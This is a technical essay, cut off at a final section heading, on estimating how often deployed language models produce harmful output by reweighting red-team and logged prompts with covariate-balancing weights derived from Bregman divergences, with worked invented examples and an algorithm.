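# Estimating deployment-wide harm rates from red-team and logged samples with covariate-balancing weights

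## From selected prompts to a deployment-wide harm rate

Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, want to know how often their models produce harmful output in ordinary use, as do regulators and outside researchers. This harm rate is the share of deployed interactions in which a fixed version of a model gives an output that is harmful under a stated rule. But most of the outputs that people have judged come from sources such as red-teamers, who deliberately look for prompts that draw harmful output, and company logs of chats that looked dangerous. Harm is far more common in these collections than in ordinary use, so its share there would overestimate the harm rate.

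Survey statisticians have the same problem with volunteer panels, whose members differ from the general population. They address it by weighting the members so that the panel resembles the population in age, region and other measured features, called covariates. For language models, the same method weights red-team or logged prompts so that they resemble production traffic in covariates such as topic, language and length. Covariate-balancing weights do this directly, by making the weighted average of each covariate equal its average in production.

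### What the harm rate counts

An evaluator has to settle four things before the harm rate is a definite number: the model version, the unit of counting (a turn, a conversation or a user), the time window and the judging rule. Let $Y$ equal 1 when the judge, who may be a person or another model, labels the output for a unit harmful, and 0 otherwise. The harm rate is then

$$\theta = P(Y = 1)$$

for a unit drawn at random from the traffic that this version handled in this window. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay on harms too rare to find by search, has the same quantity in the form $P_{x \sim D}(C(M(x)))$, where $M$ is the model, $C$ a detector of catastrophic outputs and $D$ a distribution of inputs. If $D$ is production traffic, this is a harm rate. If $D$ is the process by which a red team writes its prompts, it is the red team's chance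 of success per attempt, which is a different number about the same model.

A harm rate can differ several-fold depending on whether it counts users or messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure signs of distress or attachment in conversations, not harmful replies, but the choice of unit affects harm rates in the same way. Someone who gets one harmful reply among a hundred in a week counts as one affected user, even though only 1% of the replies they received were harmful.

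The effect of a model's version on its harm rate is hard to separate from the effect of when it was deployed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured disallowed sexual content in ChatGPT at 69.4 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5, 53.0 for GPT-5.1, 88.7 for GPT-5.2 and 110.2 for GPT-5.4. Each version was in use during different months between August 2025 and March 2026, so the differences reflect changes in both the model and what people asked of it. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single deployment than it changed from one version to the next. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, may account for some of that variation.

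The estimated harm rate also depends on the judging rule. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated judges to identical outputs from two open models under attack. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3, one classifier labeled 1.9% as harmful and another 7.7%. A third judge scored responses from 1 to 5, which gave a harm rate of 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Some of this spread is judge error, but some comes from different definitions of harm, and 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers reviewed in the study gave no definition. Weighting doesn't resolve these differences, so two evaluators who use the same prompts and weights but different judging rules still estimate different quantities.

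### Where judged outputs come from

Red-teaming is the most familiar source of selected prompts. People or programs write prompts meant to break the model, and the ones that work tend to be kept. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, a safety report on two models, scores them on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) that the company collected from human red-teamers. The attacker often picks the next prompt after reading the last answer, so the topics and phrasing don't match those of ordinary traffic.

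Retained logs are also a selected sample. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a consumer chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as violating the usage policy, and keeps data attached to user feedback for five years. When a user deletes a chat, the company normally removes it from storage within 30 days. A year-old archive will therefore over-represent flagged chats and chats with user feedback. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that chats with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions became more common over a year of feedback data. They could not say why, but one possible explanation they give is a change in who sends feedback.

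Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and consented to the release of their transcripts. People probably share fewer private troubles when they know that strangers will read the chat. The conversations are also short. About 67% of those that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had two user turns or fewer.

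A uniform log sample gives every eligible unit the same chance of selection, so its unweighted average estimates the harm rate among those units. Williams and colleagues sampled a total of about 1.3 million conversations this way. Their averages apply only to eligible conversations, however. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, API traffic, the coding product Codex, employees, enterprise customers, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models.

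### Why a large judged uniform sample is often missing

Harmful outputs are rare. Williams and colleagues measured unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide at 3.7 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. A uniform sample of 100,000 turns would contain about four cases, and chance alone would typically move the estimate by half its value. The Alignment Research Center is concerned with catastrophic outputs so rare that billions of samples might contain none.

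Evaluators who pay clinicians to label responses will want them to read hard cases, because a random sample small enough for clinicians to review may contain few or none. For OpenAI's work on mental health, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed a little over 1,800 model responses and agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, so it should expect fewer than one in a random sample of 1,800.

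Privacy limits who can label conversations. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, but they used language models to label them and viewed no user's data without permission. An unreleased model has no traffic, so its developer has to run it on prompts that users sent to an older model. Sheahan and Carroll point out that outsiders usually lack even those prompts, because laboratories cannot hand over private conversations.

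A developer can often assemble a target sample of production prompts drawn at random. This sample includes each prompt's topic, language and length, but no judgments of the outputs. The judged outputs are in the selected sample, which consists of the red-team or logged prompts.

### The harm rate as a weighted average

Combining two such samples is a standard problem in survey statistics. *A gentle introduction to data integration in survey sampling* (Kim, 2022) describes using covariates to link a representative sample that lacks the outcome to an unrepresentative sample that includes it. The covariates are useful only if harm varies with them, and it does vary with conversation topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up some 40%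 of usage.

Let $X$ stand for a prompt's covariates and $m(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ for the probability of harm given those covariates. Let $f_T(x)$ be the frequency of prompts of kind $x$ in production, and $f_S(x)$ their frequency in the selected sample. The density ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{f_T(x)}{f_S(x)}.$$

Multiplying and dividing by $f_S(x)$ turns an average over production into an average over the selected sample:

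$$\theta = \sum_x f_T(x)\, m(x) = \sum_x f_S(x)\, r(x)\, m(x).$$

So an evaluator who knew $r$ could give each judged prompt $i$ the weight $w_i = r(x_i)$ and compute

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The selection propensity $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a prompt with covariates $x$ enters the selected sample. For prompts drawn from the traffic, such as flagged logs, Bayes' rule makes $r(x)$ proportional to $1/\pi(x)$, so a kind of prompt that is half as likely to be selected should get twice the weight. The constant of proportionality cancels in $\hat\theta$. Red-team prompts were never part of the traffic, so their selection propensity is somewhat artificial, but the density ratio $r(x)$ still makes sense because it only compares how often $x$ occurs in the traffic and in the sample.

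In an invented example with one covariate, suppose 99% of production prompts are everyday requests, with a harm rate of 0.02%, and 1% are requests about weapons, with a harm rate of 2%. The overall harm rate is about 0.04%. A selected sample of 10,000 prompts contains 1,000 everyday requests and 9,000 about weapons, so its expected unweighted harm rate is about 1.8%, some 45 times too high. The density ratios, each the production share divided by the sample share, are 0.99/0.10 = 9.9 for everyday requests and 0.01/0.90 ≈ 0.011 for requests about weapons. Weighting by these ratios brings the expected estimate back to about 0.04%.

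The same example shows that the corrected estimate can still be imprecise. Half of the true harm rate comes from everyday requests, but the sample holds only 1,000 of those, with an expected 0.2 harmful outputs among them. Most likely none will appear, and the estimate will be about 0.02%. If one does, the estimate will be about 0.12%. The 9,000 weapons prompts don't help determine which estimate is closer to the true rate.

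### Inverse-propensity weighting

In practice nobody knows $r$ or $\pi$, and the classical remedy is to fit a model of selection. The evaluator pools the selected and target samples and fits a logistic regression, which predicts from the covariates the probability $e(x)$ that a pooled prompt belongs to the selected sample:

$$\log \frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} = a + b^\top x.$$

*Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, a discussion of a review by Wu, credits Rivers (2007) with first using the reciprocal of such a fitted probability as the weight. It also notes that when the weights appear in the denominator as well, as in $\hat\theta$, the probabilities need to be correct only up to a constant factor.

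In an unweighted pool, the density ratio is proportional to the odds $(1-e(x))/e(x)$, not to $1/e(x)$. When a survey scales its reference sample up to a whole population, the fitted probabilities are tiny and the two nearly agree, so the distinction matters less in most surveys than it does here. In the weapons example, with a target sample of 10,000 as well, $e$ is about 0.99 for weapons prompts. The odds correctly give these prompts a weight of 0.011, but the reciprocal gives them 1.01, which raises the estimate from 0.04% to about 0.9%.

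Even with the right formula, the weights are sensitive to errors in the propensity when it is small. The derivative of $1/\pi$ is $-1/\pi^2$, so an error of a given size changes the weight more when $\pi$ is smaller. Underestimating a propensity of 0.5 by 0.0005 leaves the weight at about 2, but the same error on a propensity of 0.001 raises the weight from 1,000 to 2,000, so every harmful output of that kind counts double. Kim warns that the estimator can be unstable for this reason when the selected sample is small relative to the population. This is a problem for a sample of dangerous-looking prompts, because the ordinary prompts that make up most of production have small propensities. The selection model has few selected examples of them to learn from, and those examples get the largest weights. Balancing weights avoid the inversion by solving for the weights directly.

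### Three conditions

Weighting recovers the harm rate only under three conditions on how the prompts entered the sample, which the results in later sections also assume.

The first condition is overlap, which means that every kind of prompt found in production has some chance of entering the selected sample, or $\pi(x) > 0$. A sample of short chats fails this condition if production includes long sessions in which the model edits files and runs tools, because weighting the short chats cannot make them represent those sessions. WildChat comes close to being such a sample. Sheahan and Carroll used it to predict rates in production, and their errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most tied to such agentic work as in the rest. An evaluator can at least look for this failure by comparing the covariates of the selected and production samples, as Kim suggests.

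Selection is ignorable if, given the covariates $X$, whether a prompt is selected is independent of whether it draws harm ($Y$): $P(S=1 \mid X, Y) = P(S=1 \mid X)$, where $S=1$ marks a selected prompt. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", an evaluation set that Williams and colleagues used as a baseline, consists of production prompts that had already induced misbehaviour. Suppose two questions about medication match in topic, language and length, but one is in the set because an earlier model answered it badly. The new model will probably fail on that question more often than on the other, and weighting on these three covariates won't correct for the difference.

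The last condition is that the harm probability given the covariates, $m(x)$, is the same in both samples. Ignorability already implies this when the selected prompts and their outputs come straight from the traffic in question. When they come from elsewhere, it is an additional assumption. Suppose red-teamers use a model through a bare API, while the public product adds a system prompt that tells the model to refuse questions about drug doses. The red-teamers' copy then gives harmful answers to the same question more often, so the weighted estimate is too high however well the topics match. The problem arises in practice even inside a lab. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own production prompts again in a test environment, some rates differed substantially from those in production.

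Covariates alone cannot show whether the last two conditions hold, because the target sample has no judged outputs. Kim calls the assumption of ignorable selection unverifiable and recommends either a sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumption to see how far the estimate moves, or a follow-up subsample if the budget allows.

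## How minimising a Bregman divergence produces the weights

Balancing weights must satisfy one equation for each covariate average the evaluator wants to match. With a thousand red-team prompts and a few dozen averages, infinitely many sets of weights usually satisfy these equations, and they can imply very different harm rates. Evaluators usually choose the set closest to equal weights, which distorts the sample no more than balance requires. A Bregman divergence is one way to measure this closeness. The choice of divergence affects whether weights can be negative and implies an assumption about how the prompts entered the sample.

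### Many weights give the same averages

This invented example has four kinds of prompt, one for each combination of two yes-or-no features. Feature A is a dangerous subject, such as weapons. Feature B is role-play framing, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character.

| Kind of prompt | Share of production | Harm probability | Red-team prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.004 | 0.2 | 500 |
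| A only | 0.016 | 0.01 | 200 |
| B only | 0.046 | 0.002 | 200 |
| Neither | 0.934 | 0.0001 | 100 |

Multiplying each production share by its harm probability and adding the results gives the true harm rate, about 115 harmful outputs per 100,000 prompts. The unweighted red-team sample has an expected rate of 10,241 per 100,000, 89 times too high. Half of its prompts combine a dangerous subject with role-play, compared with 0.4% of production prompts.

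Suppose the evaluator balances only the overall shares of A and B, which are 2% and 5% in production. Let $t$ be the share of the total weight that falls on prompts with both features. Balance then fixes the rest: prompts with A only get $0.02-t$, prompts with B only get $0.05-t$, and prompts with neither get $0.93+t$. The expected estimate is

$$0.2t + 0.01(0.02-t) + 0.002(0.05-t) + 0.0001(0.93+t) = 0.000393 + 0.1881\,t.$$

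The right value of $t$ is 0.004, but the evaluator can't work that out from the two averages. Any $t$ between 0 and 0.02 keeps all the weights non-negative. So non-negative weights that match production exactly on A and on B can give any estimate from 39 to 416 per 100,000.

The coefficient 0.1881 is the harm probability that the combination of the two features adds beyond their separate effects. If the effects just added up, prompts with both features would have a harm probability of 0.01 + 0.002 − 0.0001 = 0.0119 instead of 0.2. The coefficient would then be zero, and every set of balancing weights would have the same expected estimate.

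### The closest weights to uniform

Let $F$ be a strictly convex function, meaning that its curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact. The Bregman divergence of $u$ from $v$ is the gap at $u$ between the curve and the tangent drawn at $v$:

$$D_F(u\,\|\,v) = F(u) - F(v) - F'(v)(u-v).$$

The Bregman divergence is zero when $u=v$ and positive otherwise. With $F(u)=u^2/2$, it is half the squared difference, $(u-v)^2/2$. With $F(u)=u\log u-u$, it is $u\log(u/v)-u+v$, a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that doesn't require $u$ and $v$ to be probabilities.

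*A Framework for Covariate Balance using Bregman Distances* (Josey, Juarez-Colunga and colleagues, 2020) uses these divergences to choose balancing weights for medical studies where doctors, rather than chance, decide who gets a treatment. One version of the method weights the untreated patients to resemble the treated ones. It also works here if we replace the untreated patients with the selected sample and the treated patients with production.

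Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of functions of a prompt's covariates that the evaluator wants to balance. It always includes the constant 1, and in the example it also includes the indicators of A and B. Let $\bar\phi_T$ be the average of $\phi$ over the target sample, and scale the $n$ weights so that they average 1. Uniform weights are then all equal to 1, and $w_i$ estimates the density ratio $r(x_i)$. The weights solve

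$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_F(w_i\,\|\,1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\phi(x_i)=\bar\phi_T.$$

An evaluator who knows part of the selection process can choose better starting weights than uniform ones. If a company keeps every flagged chat and one in a hundred of the others, the natural starting weights are 1 for the flagged chats and 100 for the rest. To allow for this, Josey and colleagues' version replaces the 1 in $D_F(w_i\,\|\,1)$ with a known sampling weight $q_i$.

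To solve the problem, attach a vector of multipliers $\lambda$ to the balance equations and form the Lagrangian:

$$L(w,\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_i D_F(w_i\,\|\,1)-\lambda^\top\Big[\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi_T\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives $F'(w_i)-F'(1)=\lambda^\top\phi(x_i)$. Since $\phi$ includes a constant, the number $F'(1)$ can be absorbed into that constant's coefficient. Writing $\beta$ for the adjusted coefficients,

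$$w_i=(F')^{-1}\big(\beta^\top\phi(x_i)\big).$$

The thousand unknown weights have become a handful of unknown coefficients, one per balanced function. Substituting this expression into the Lagrangian leaves a problem in $\beta$ alone, called the dual:

$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_i F^*\big(\beta^\top\phi(x_i)\big)-\beta^\top\bar\phi_T,\qquad F^*(u)=\max_t\,\{ut-F(t)\}.$$

For Kullback–Leibler divergence, $F^*(u)$ is $e^u$. The dual is convex, so standard software can solve it quickly even for large samples. Josey and colleagues prove that if a solution exists inside the range of weights that $F$ allows, the weights are unique and the original problem and the dual have the same optimal value.

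The dual depends on production traffic only through the averages $\bar\phi_T$. A company could therefore give an outside evaluator the topic mix, language mix and average length of its traffic without releasing any chats. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) mentions earlier work on a similar situation in medicine, where researchers have only covariate summaries for the target population and use Kullback–Leibler weights to generalise to it.

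### Fitting the density ratio

The same weights come out of a different problem, in which the evaluator tries to learn the density ratio as a function of the covariates. Hines and Miles (2026), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, start here. Let $\rho(x)$ be a candidate for the true ratio $r(x)$, and measure its error by the average divergence over the selected sample,

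$$E_S\big[D_F(r(X)\,\|\,\rho(X))\big]=E_S\big[F(r)-F(\rho)-F'(\rho)(r-\rho)\big].$$

This looks useless at first, because $r$ is unknown. But $F(r)$ doesn't depend on the candidate, so the evaluator can drop it. The only other place where $r$ appears is the product $r\,F'(\rho)$, and weighting the selected sample by $r$ turns its averages into production averages: $E_S[r\,F'(\rho)]=E_T[F'(\rho)]$. What remains is

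$$R(\rho)=E_S\big[F'(\rho)\,\rho-F(\rho)\big]-E_T\big[F'(\rho)\big],$$

and the evaluator can estimate both terms from the two samples. For squared error, $R$ is half the average of $\rho^2$ over the selected prompts minus the average of $\rho$ over the target prompts. For Kullback–Leibler divergence it is the average of $\rho$ over the selected prompts minus the average of $\log\rho$ over the target prompts.

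Now suppose the evaluator chooses a model in which $F'(\rho(x))=\beta^\top\phi(x)$. In statistical terms, $F'$ is the link function. The expression $F'(\rho)\rho-F(\rho)$ then equals $F^*(\beta^\top\phi)$, and the empirical version of $R$ is exactly the dual problem above. Setting its derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\rho(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)=\bar\phi_T,$$

which are the balance equations. The evaluator never imposed them here. They hold because the best-fitting $\beta$ has to satisfy them. Kato (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Debiased Machine Learning*, proves this for any strictly convex $F$ with the matching link. For squared error, *Generated outcomes as generated regressors* (2026) extends the equivalence to problems with several stages of treatment, where balancing and fitting again give the same weights at each stage.

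If the link doesn't match the divergence, the fit can still be good, but the balance equations no longer follow. In *A Unified Theory for Causal Inference*, Kato (2025) notes that a logistic model fitted by squared error loses the balancing property. Logistic regression, which most evaluators would try first, is also mismatched. Hines and Miles show that its loss comes from $F(t)=t\log t-(1+t)\log(1+t)$. The matching link would make $\log[\rho/(1+\rho)]$ linear in the covariates, but logistic regression makes $\log\rho$ linear.

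The size of the resulting imbalance depends on the data. In the four-cell example, if the evaluator fits a logistic regression on A and B using a target sample of 1,000 prompts with exactly the production shares, the weighted sample has 2.07% of its weight on dangerous subjects and 5.19% on role-play, instead of 2% and 5%. These errors are small, but they can be much larger with many covariates and a badly skewed sample, so the evaluator has to check for them.

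### What the weights assume about selection

The formula $w=(F')^{-1}(\beta^\top\phi)$ is itself a model of selection, even though the evaluator never fits a separate propensity model or explicitly states why some prompts are in the sample. Once the evaluator has picked a divergence and a list of functions to balance, the density ratio can only take the shapes that this formula allows, and those shapes correspond to a particular kind of selection propensity.

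For Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula makes $\log w$ linear in the balanced functions. The density ratio is proportional to the odds that a pooled prompt comes from the target sample, so using these weights means assuming that the log odds are linear in the same functions. Logistic regression relies on the same assumption about selection but chooses the coefficients differently.

Zhao (2016), in *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions*, reached the same conclusion starting from the propensity score. Zhao kept the logistic model but replaced the usual likelihood with a loss suited to the quantity of interest. When selected prompts are weighted to represent the target, the loss is $1/e$ for each selected prompt and $\log[e/(1-e)]$ for each target prompt, where $e$ is again the probability of belonging to the selected sample. Substituting $\rho=(1-e)/e$ turns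 these into $1+\rho$ and $-\log\rho$. With equal sample sizes, their sum is the Kullback–Leibler version of $R$ up to a constant. Zhao also found that the ordinary likelihood balances a different population, which lies between the two samples and consists of units that could plausibly have come from either.

Squared error makes the density ratio linear in the balanced functions, so each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. This is a strange assumption for red-team data. If a dangerous subject makes a prompt a hundred times rarer in production than in the sample, and role-play makes it forty times rarer, multiplying the two effects is more natural than subtracting both from a common starting value.

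Kwon, Kim and Qiu (2025), in *A General Approach for Calibration Weighting under Missing at Random*, fit a model of the selection propensity and then add a function of the estimated propensity to the quantities to balance. The weights can then reproduce the inverse propensity if the fitted model is correct, whichever divergence the evaluator uses. Another constraint limits the effect of errors in the fitted coefficients.

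### Squared error against Kullback–Leibler divergence

In the four-cell example, the choice of divergence matters a lot when the balance equations cover only A and B. For each method, the table gives the share of the total weight on prompts with both features and the expected estimate.

| Weights | Weight on A-and-B prompts | Harmful outputs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10,241 |
| Squared error, unconstrained | −40.7% | −7,613 |
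| Squared error, kept non-negative | 0% | 39 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.12% | 62 |
| Any of these divergences, with A-and-B also balanced | 0.4% | 115 |

The unconstrained squared-error weights are $5.23-3.10A-2.95B$, where A and B are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A prompt with neither feature gets a weight of 5.23, one with either feature alone gets a little over 2, and one with both gets −0.81. The red-team sample has 500 prompts with both features, with an expected 100 harmful outputs among them, so they contribute −8,136 per 100,000 to the estimate. The other 500 prompts contribute 523. The weighted shares of A and B are still exactly right, because the negative weight on prompts with both features cancels an excess of prompts with one feature.

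Using linear regression to predict harm from A and B, fitted on the red-team sample and evaluated at the production averages, gives the same nonsensical answer of −7,613 per 100,000. *Imputation is all you need* (2026) discusses a body of work showing that regression implicitly produces balancing weights, and for squared error the correspondence is exact. The red-team sample has too few ordinary prompts to constrain the regression, which also has no term for the extra harm when A and B occur together. As a result, it predicts a harm probability of −8.5% for a prompt with neither feature, and such prompts make up 93% of production.

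Keeping the squared-error weights non-negative removes the absurd result, but the estimate is still wrong. The constraint sets the weight on A-and-B prompts to zero, so the evaluator discards all 500. The weighted sample must still contain 2% dangerous subjects and 5% role-play, and all of these now come from prompts with only one of the two features. The estimate of 39 per 100,000 is what the harm rate would be if no production prompt combined the two, and it is the lowest value that any non-negative balancing weights can give. It is a third of the true rate, even though the red team found the most harmful kind of prompt and tested it 500 times.

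Kullback–Leibler weights are exponentials, so they are always positive. A prompt with neither feature gets a weight of 9.31. Feature A multiplies this by about 0.010 and feature B by about 0.026, so a prompt with both gets 0.0025. The correct weight is 0.008, which is the combination's share of production (0.004) divided by its share of the sample (0.5). The method's weight is too low because it keeps the sample's association between the two features. In the red-team data the odds of role-play are 1.25 times as high for dangerous subjects as for others, while in production they are 5.1 times as high. The weights correct how often each feature appears but leave prompts with both at 0.12% of the total weight, compared with 0.4% of production. The resulting estimate is 62 per 100,000.

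If the evaluator also balances the combination A-and-B, there are four equations, counting the one for the total weight, and four kinds of prompt, so the equations determine the weight for each kind. These weights equal the true density ratios whichever divergence the evaluator uses, and the expected estimate is 115. Even unconstrained squared error gives positive weights, because the linear formula now has a coefficient for the combination.

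The failure at 62 is hard to detect from the weights alone. Kwon and colleagues prove a version of Pythagoras's theorem for Bregman divergences. For any weights that satisfy the balance equations, the divergence from the starting weights equals the divergence from the fitted weights plus the fitted weights' own divergence from the starting weights. The true density ratios satisfy the balance equations in this example, so the theorem applies to them. Their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform weights is 1.9595, of which 1.9573 is between the uniform and fitted weights and 0.0022 is between the fitted weights and the true ratios. The fitted weights are almost perfect by this measure but miss nearly half of the harm, because the remaining error falls on a rare kind of production prompt that accounts for 70% of production's harmful outputs.

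Kwon and colleagues suggest watching how far the divergence rises when an evaluator adds constraints, because a large rise can mean the evaluator has asked for too much balance from a sample with poor overlap. Here, balancing A-and-B raises the divergence by only 0.0022. But a small rise doesn't mean that the constraint was unimportant, since it moved the estimate from 62 to 115.

Kato (2026) remarks that when weights balance the chosen functions exactly, the choice of divergence no longer affects the weighted estimate. This is true if the harm probability is a linear combination of the balanced functions. It is false in the example when the evaluator balances only A and B, because harm depends on how A and B interact. People use role-play in jailbreaks because it changes how the model responds to a dangerous subject, so evaluators of language models should usually expect such interactions.

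### Other divergences

Squared error and Kullback–Leibler are the most common choices, but any strictly convex $F$ defines a method. In the table, $u$ stands for $\beta^\top\phi(x)$.

| Divergence | $F(t)$ | Implied weight | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $t^2/2$ | $u$ | any number |
| Kullback–Leibler | $t\log t-t$ | $e^u$ | above 0 |
| Itakura–Saito | $-\log t$ | $-1/u$ | above 0 |
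| Negative binomial | $t\log t-(1+t)\log(1+t)$ | $e^u/(1-e^u)$ | above 0 |
| Shifted entropy | $(t-1)\log(t-1)-t$ | $1+e^u$ | above 1 |

Shifted entropy suits logs that a company has kept from its own traffic. If each weight is the number of production chats that a kept chat represents, it can't be less than 1, because the chat represents at least itself. The form $1+e^u$ is the reciprocal of a logistic probability, so using these weights assumes a logistic model for whether the company keeps a chat. The lower limit of 1 has no justification for red-team prompts, which were never part of the traffic.

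Itakura–Saito divergence, which engineers have used in audio analysis, has the same generating function as empirical likelihood, a method from survey statistics. Hines and Miles believe that nobody had used it to learn density ratios before. Minimising this divergence makes the reciprocal of the weight linear. In the four-cell example, with only A and B balanced, it gives an estimate of 295 per 100,000 and puts 1.36% of the weight on A-and-B prompts, more than three times the correct amount. Kullback–Leibler weights put about a third of the correct amount on these prompts. Both sets of weights are positive and balance A and B exactly.

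Hines and Miles show that a divergence puts most emphasis on getting the density ratio right where the second derivative $F''$ is large. $F''$ is 1 everywhere for squared error, $1/t$ for Kullback–Leibler and $1/t^2$ for Itakura–Saito, so the last two put more emphasis on small ratios. Small ratios belong to the prompts that a red team over-samples, such as those with both features in the example, and these prompts often account for much of the harm. This favours Kullback–Leibler over squared error for red-team data. But greater emphasis can't make up for a missing function, as the Itakura–Saito estimate of 295 shows.

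Some families of divergences connect the named cases. Kato (2026) uses Basu's power divergence, which gives squared error when its parameter $\omega$ is 1 and approaches Kullback–Leibler as $\omega$ falls to zero. *Generic Covariate Adjustment for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) chooses weights close to uniform under the Cressie–Read family, which gives squared distance, entropy or empirical likelihood depending on the value of one parameter. An evaluator can vary the parameter gradually and see how much the estimated harm rate changes. If it changes a lot while the balanced averages stay fixed, the estimate depends on the assumed form of the weights, and probably on some combination of features that the evaluator left out.

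### Where the method came from

Deville and Särndal introduced the first version, calibration, in survey statistics in 1992. Calibration adjusts a survey's weights as little as possible until the weighted totals match known population totals. They allowed several measures of distance between the old weights and the new. In surveys the starting weights usually come from a known sampling design, so the adjustment tends to be small. A red-team sample has no such design, so the adjustment determines nearly all of the variation in its weights.

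Hainmueller brought the idea to political science in 2012 under the name entropy balancing, which chooses weights by Kullback–Leibler divergence so that an untreated group matches a treated one. Imai and Ratkovic's covariate balancing propensity score, published in 2014, instead starts from a logistic model of the propensity score, whose coefficients are chosen so that the inverse-propensity weights balance the covariates. In 2015 Zubizarreta proposed the squared-error method under the name stable balancing weights, which have the smallest variance among weights that satisfy the balance conditions.

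Zhao showed that fitting a propensity score by a tailored loss and solving for balancing weights directly, which had looked like competing techniques, are dual to each other. Zhao also illustrated why the loss matters, using one simulated dataset of 200 units and eight covariates. A series of logistic regressions fitted by likelihood never brought every covariate within the usual tolerance, while the tailored loss balanced all eight after three steps. Josey and colleagues then generalised the problem to Bregman divergences, recovered entropy balancing and the covariate balancing propensity score as special cases, and identified when calibration gives the same weights.

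Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile been estimating density ratios, mainly to adapt a model trained on one population to another. According to Hines and Miles, Sugiyama and colleagues introduced a Kullback–Leibler method in 2007, Kanamori and colleagues introduced a squared-error method in 2009, and two groups had extended the approach to Bregman divergences in general by 2012. Hines and Miles connect this work with a regression method that economists use to learn weights for causal questions. Kato's two papers identify which link functions turn a density-ratio fit into balancing weights, and Kwon and colleagues add the propensity model back as a constraint.

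All of this work concerns surveys, medical and economic data, or general prediction problems. *BSO* (2026), which treats safety alignment as density-ratio matching, applies a Bregman divergence to language models, but uses it to train a model rather than to estimate how often a deployed one causes harm.

### The algorithm

For a red-team or logged sample, the procedure is as follows.

1. Settle what the harm rate counts, and judge the outputs in the selected sample.
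2. Draw a random target sample of production prompts, and measure the same covariates in both samples with the same tools.
3. Choose the functions $\phi$ to balance. Include the constant 1, each important covariate, and the combinations that are likely to change the harm probability.
4. Compute the averages $\bar\phi_T$ over the target sample.
5. Choose the divergence. Kullback–Leibler is a reasonable default for red-team prompts because it keeps the weights positive.
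6. Find the $\hat\beta$ that minimises $\frac1n\sum_i F^*(\beta^\top\phi(x_i))-\beta^\top\bar\phi_T$. For Kullback–Leibler, replace $F^*$ with the exponential function.
7. Compute the weights $w_i=(F')^{-1}(\hat\beta^\top\phi(x_i))$.
8. Check that the weighted averages match $\bar\phi_T$, and look for a few prompts that carry most of the weight.
9. Estimate the harm rate as $\sum_i w_iY_i/\sum_i w_i$.

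The third step needs the most thought. The four-cell example has only one combination, but twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs, and the target sample may contain few prompts with any given pair. A sample of 1,000 production prompts would include about four with both a dangerous subject and role-play. If by chance it included six, the balanced share would be 0.6% instead of 0.4%, and the expected harm rate would rise from 115 to 152 per 100,000. Measuring covariates takes less work than judging outputs, so an evaluator can often collect a target sample large enough to avoid this error.

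Sometimes no weights satisfy the equations. If every red-team prompt has a dangerous subject, the weighted share of dangerous subjects is 100% under any weights, so it cannot match a production share of 2%. Even when there are far more prompts than equations, there may be no solution with positive weights. If the shortest red-team prompt has 60 words and the average production prompt has 40, only negative weights can match the average length. Minimising squared error may then give weights that look balanced but rely entirely on extrapolation. Minimising Kullback–Leibler divergence has no solution, and the software will report a failure or let the coefficients grow without bound. This failure is useful to an evaluator because it shows a kind of prompt that the red team should have tested.

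A penalty on the coefficients allows approximate rather than exact balance. Kato (2026) shows that adding $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ to the objective is equivalent to letting each weighted average miss its target by at most $\lambda$. The evaluator gives up some balance for less extreme weights. Rescaling the covariates first is sensible, because a miss of 0.01 is trivial for a length in words but large for a feature that only 2% of prompts have.

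Evaluators who don't want to list the functions by hand can fit $\rho$ with gradient-boosted trees or a neural network, as Hines and Miles do, by minimising the empirical version of $R$. The software then finds combinations of features, and the evaluator can test the fit on prompts held back from training. However, this loses the exact balance, which Kato (2026) points out is guaranteed only on the data used for fitting, and only when the optimiser reaches the exact minimum of a model with the matching link. With a neural network, the evaluator should compute the remaining imbalance for every covariate that matters and report the largest.

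## Bias and variance when selection does not depend on the model's answers

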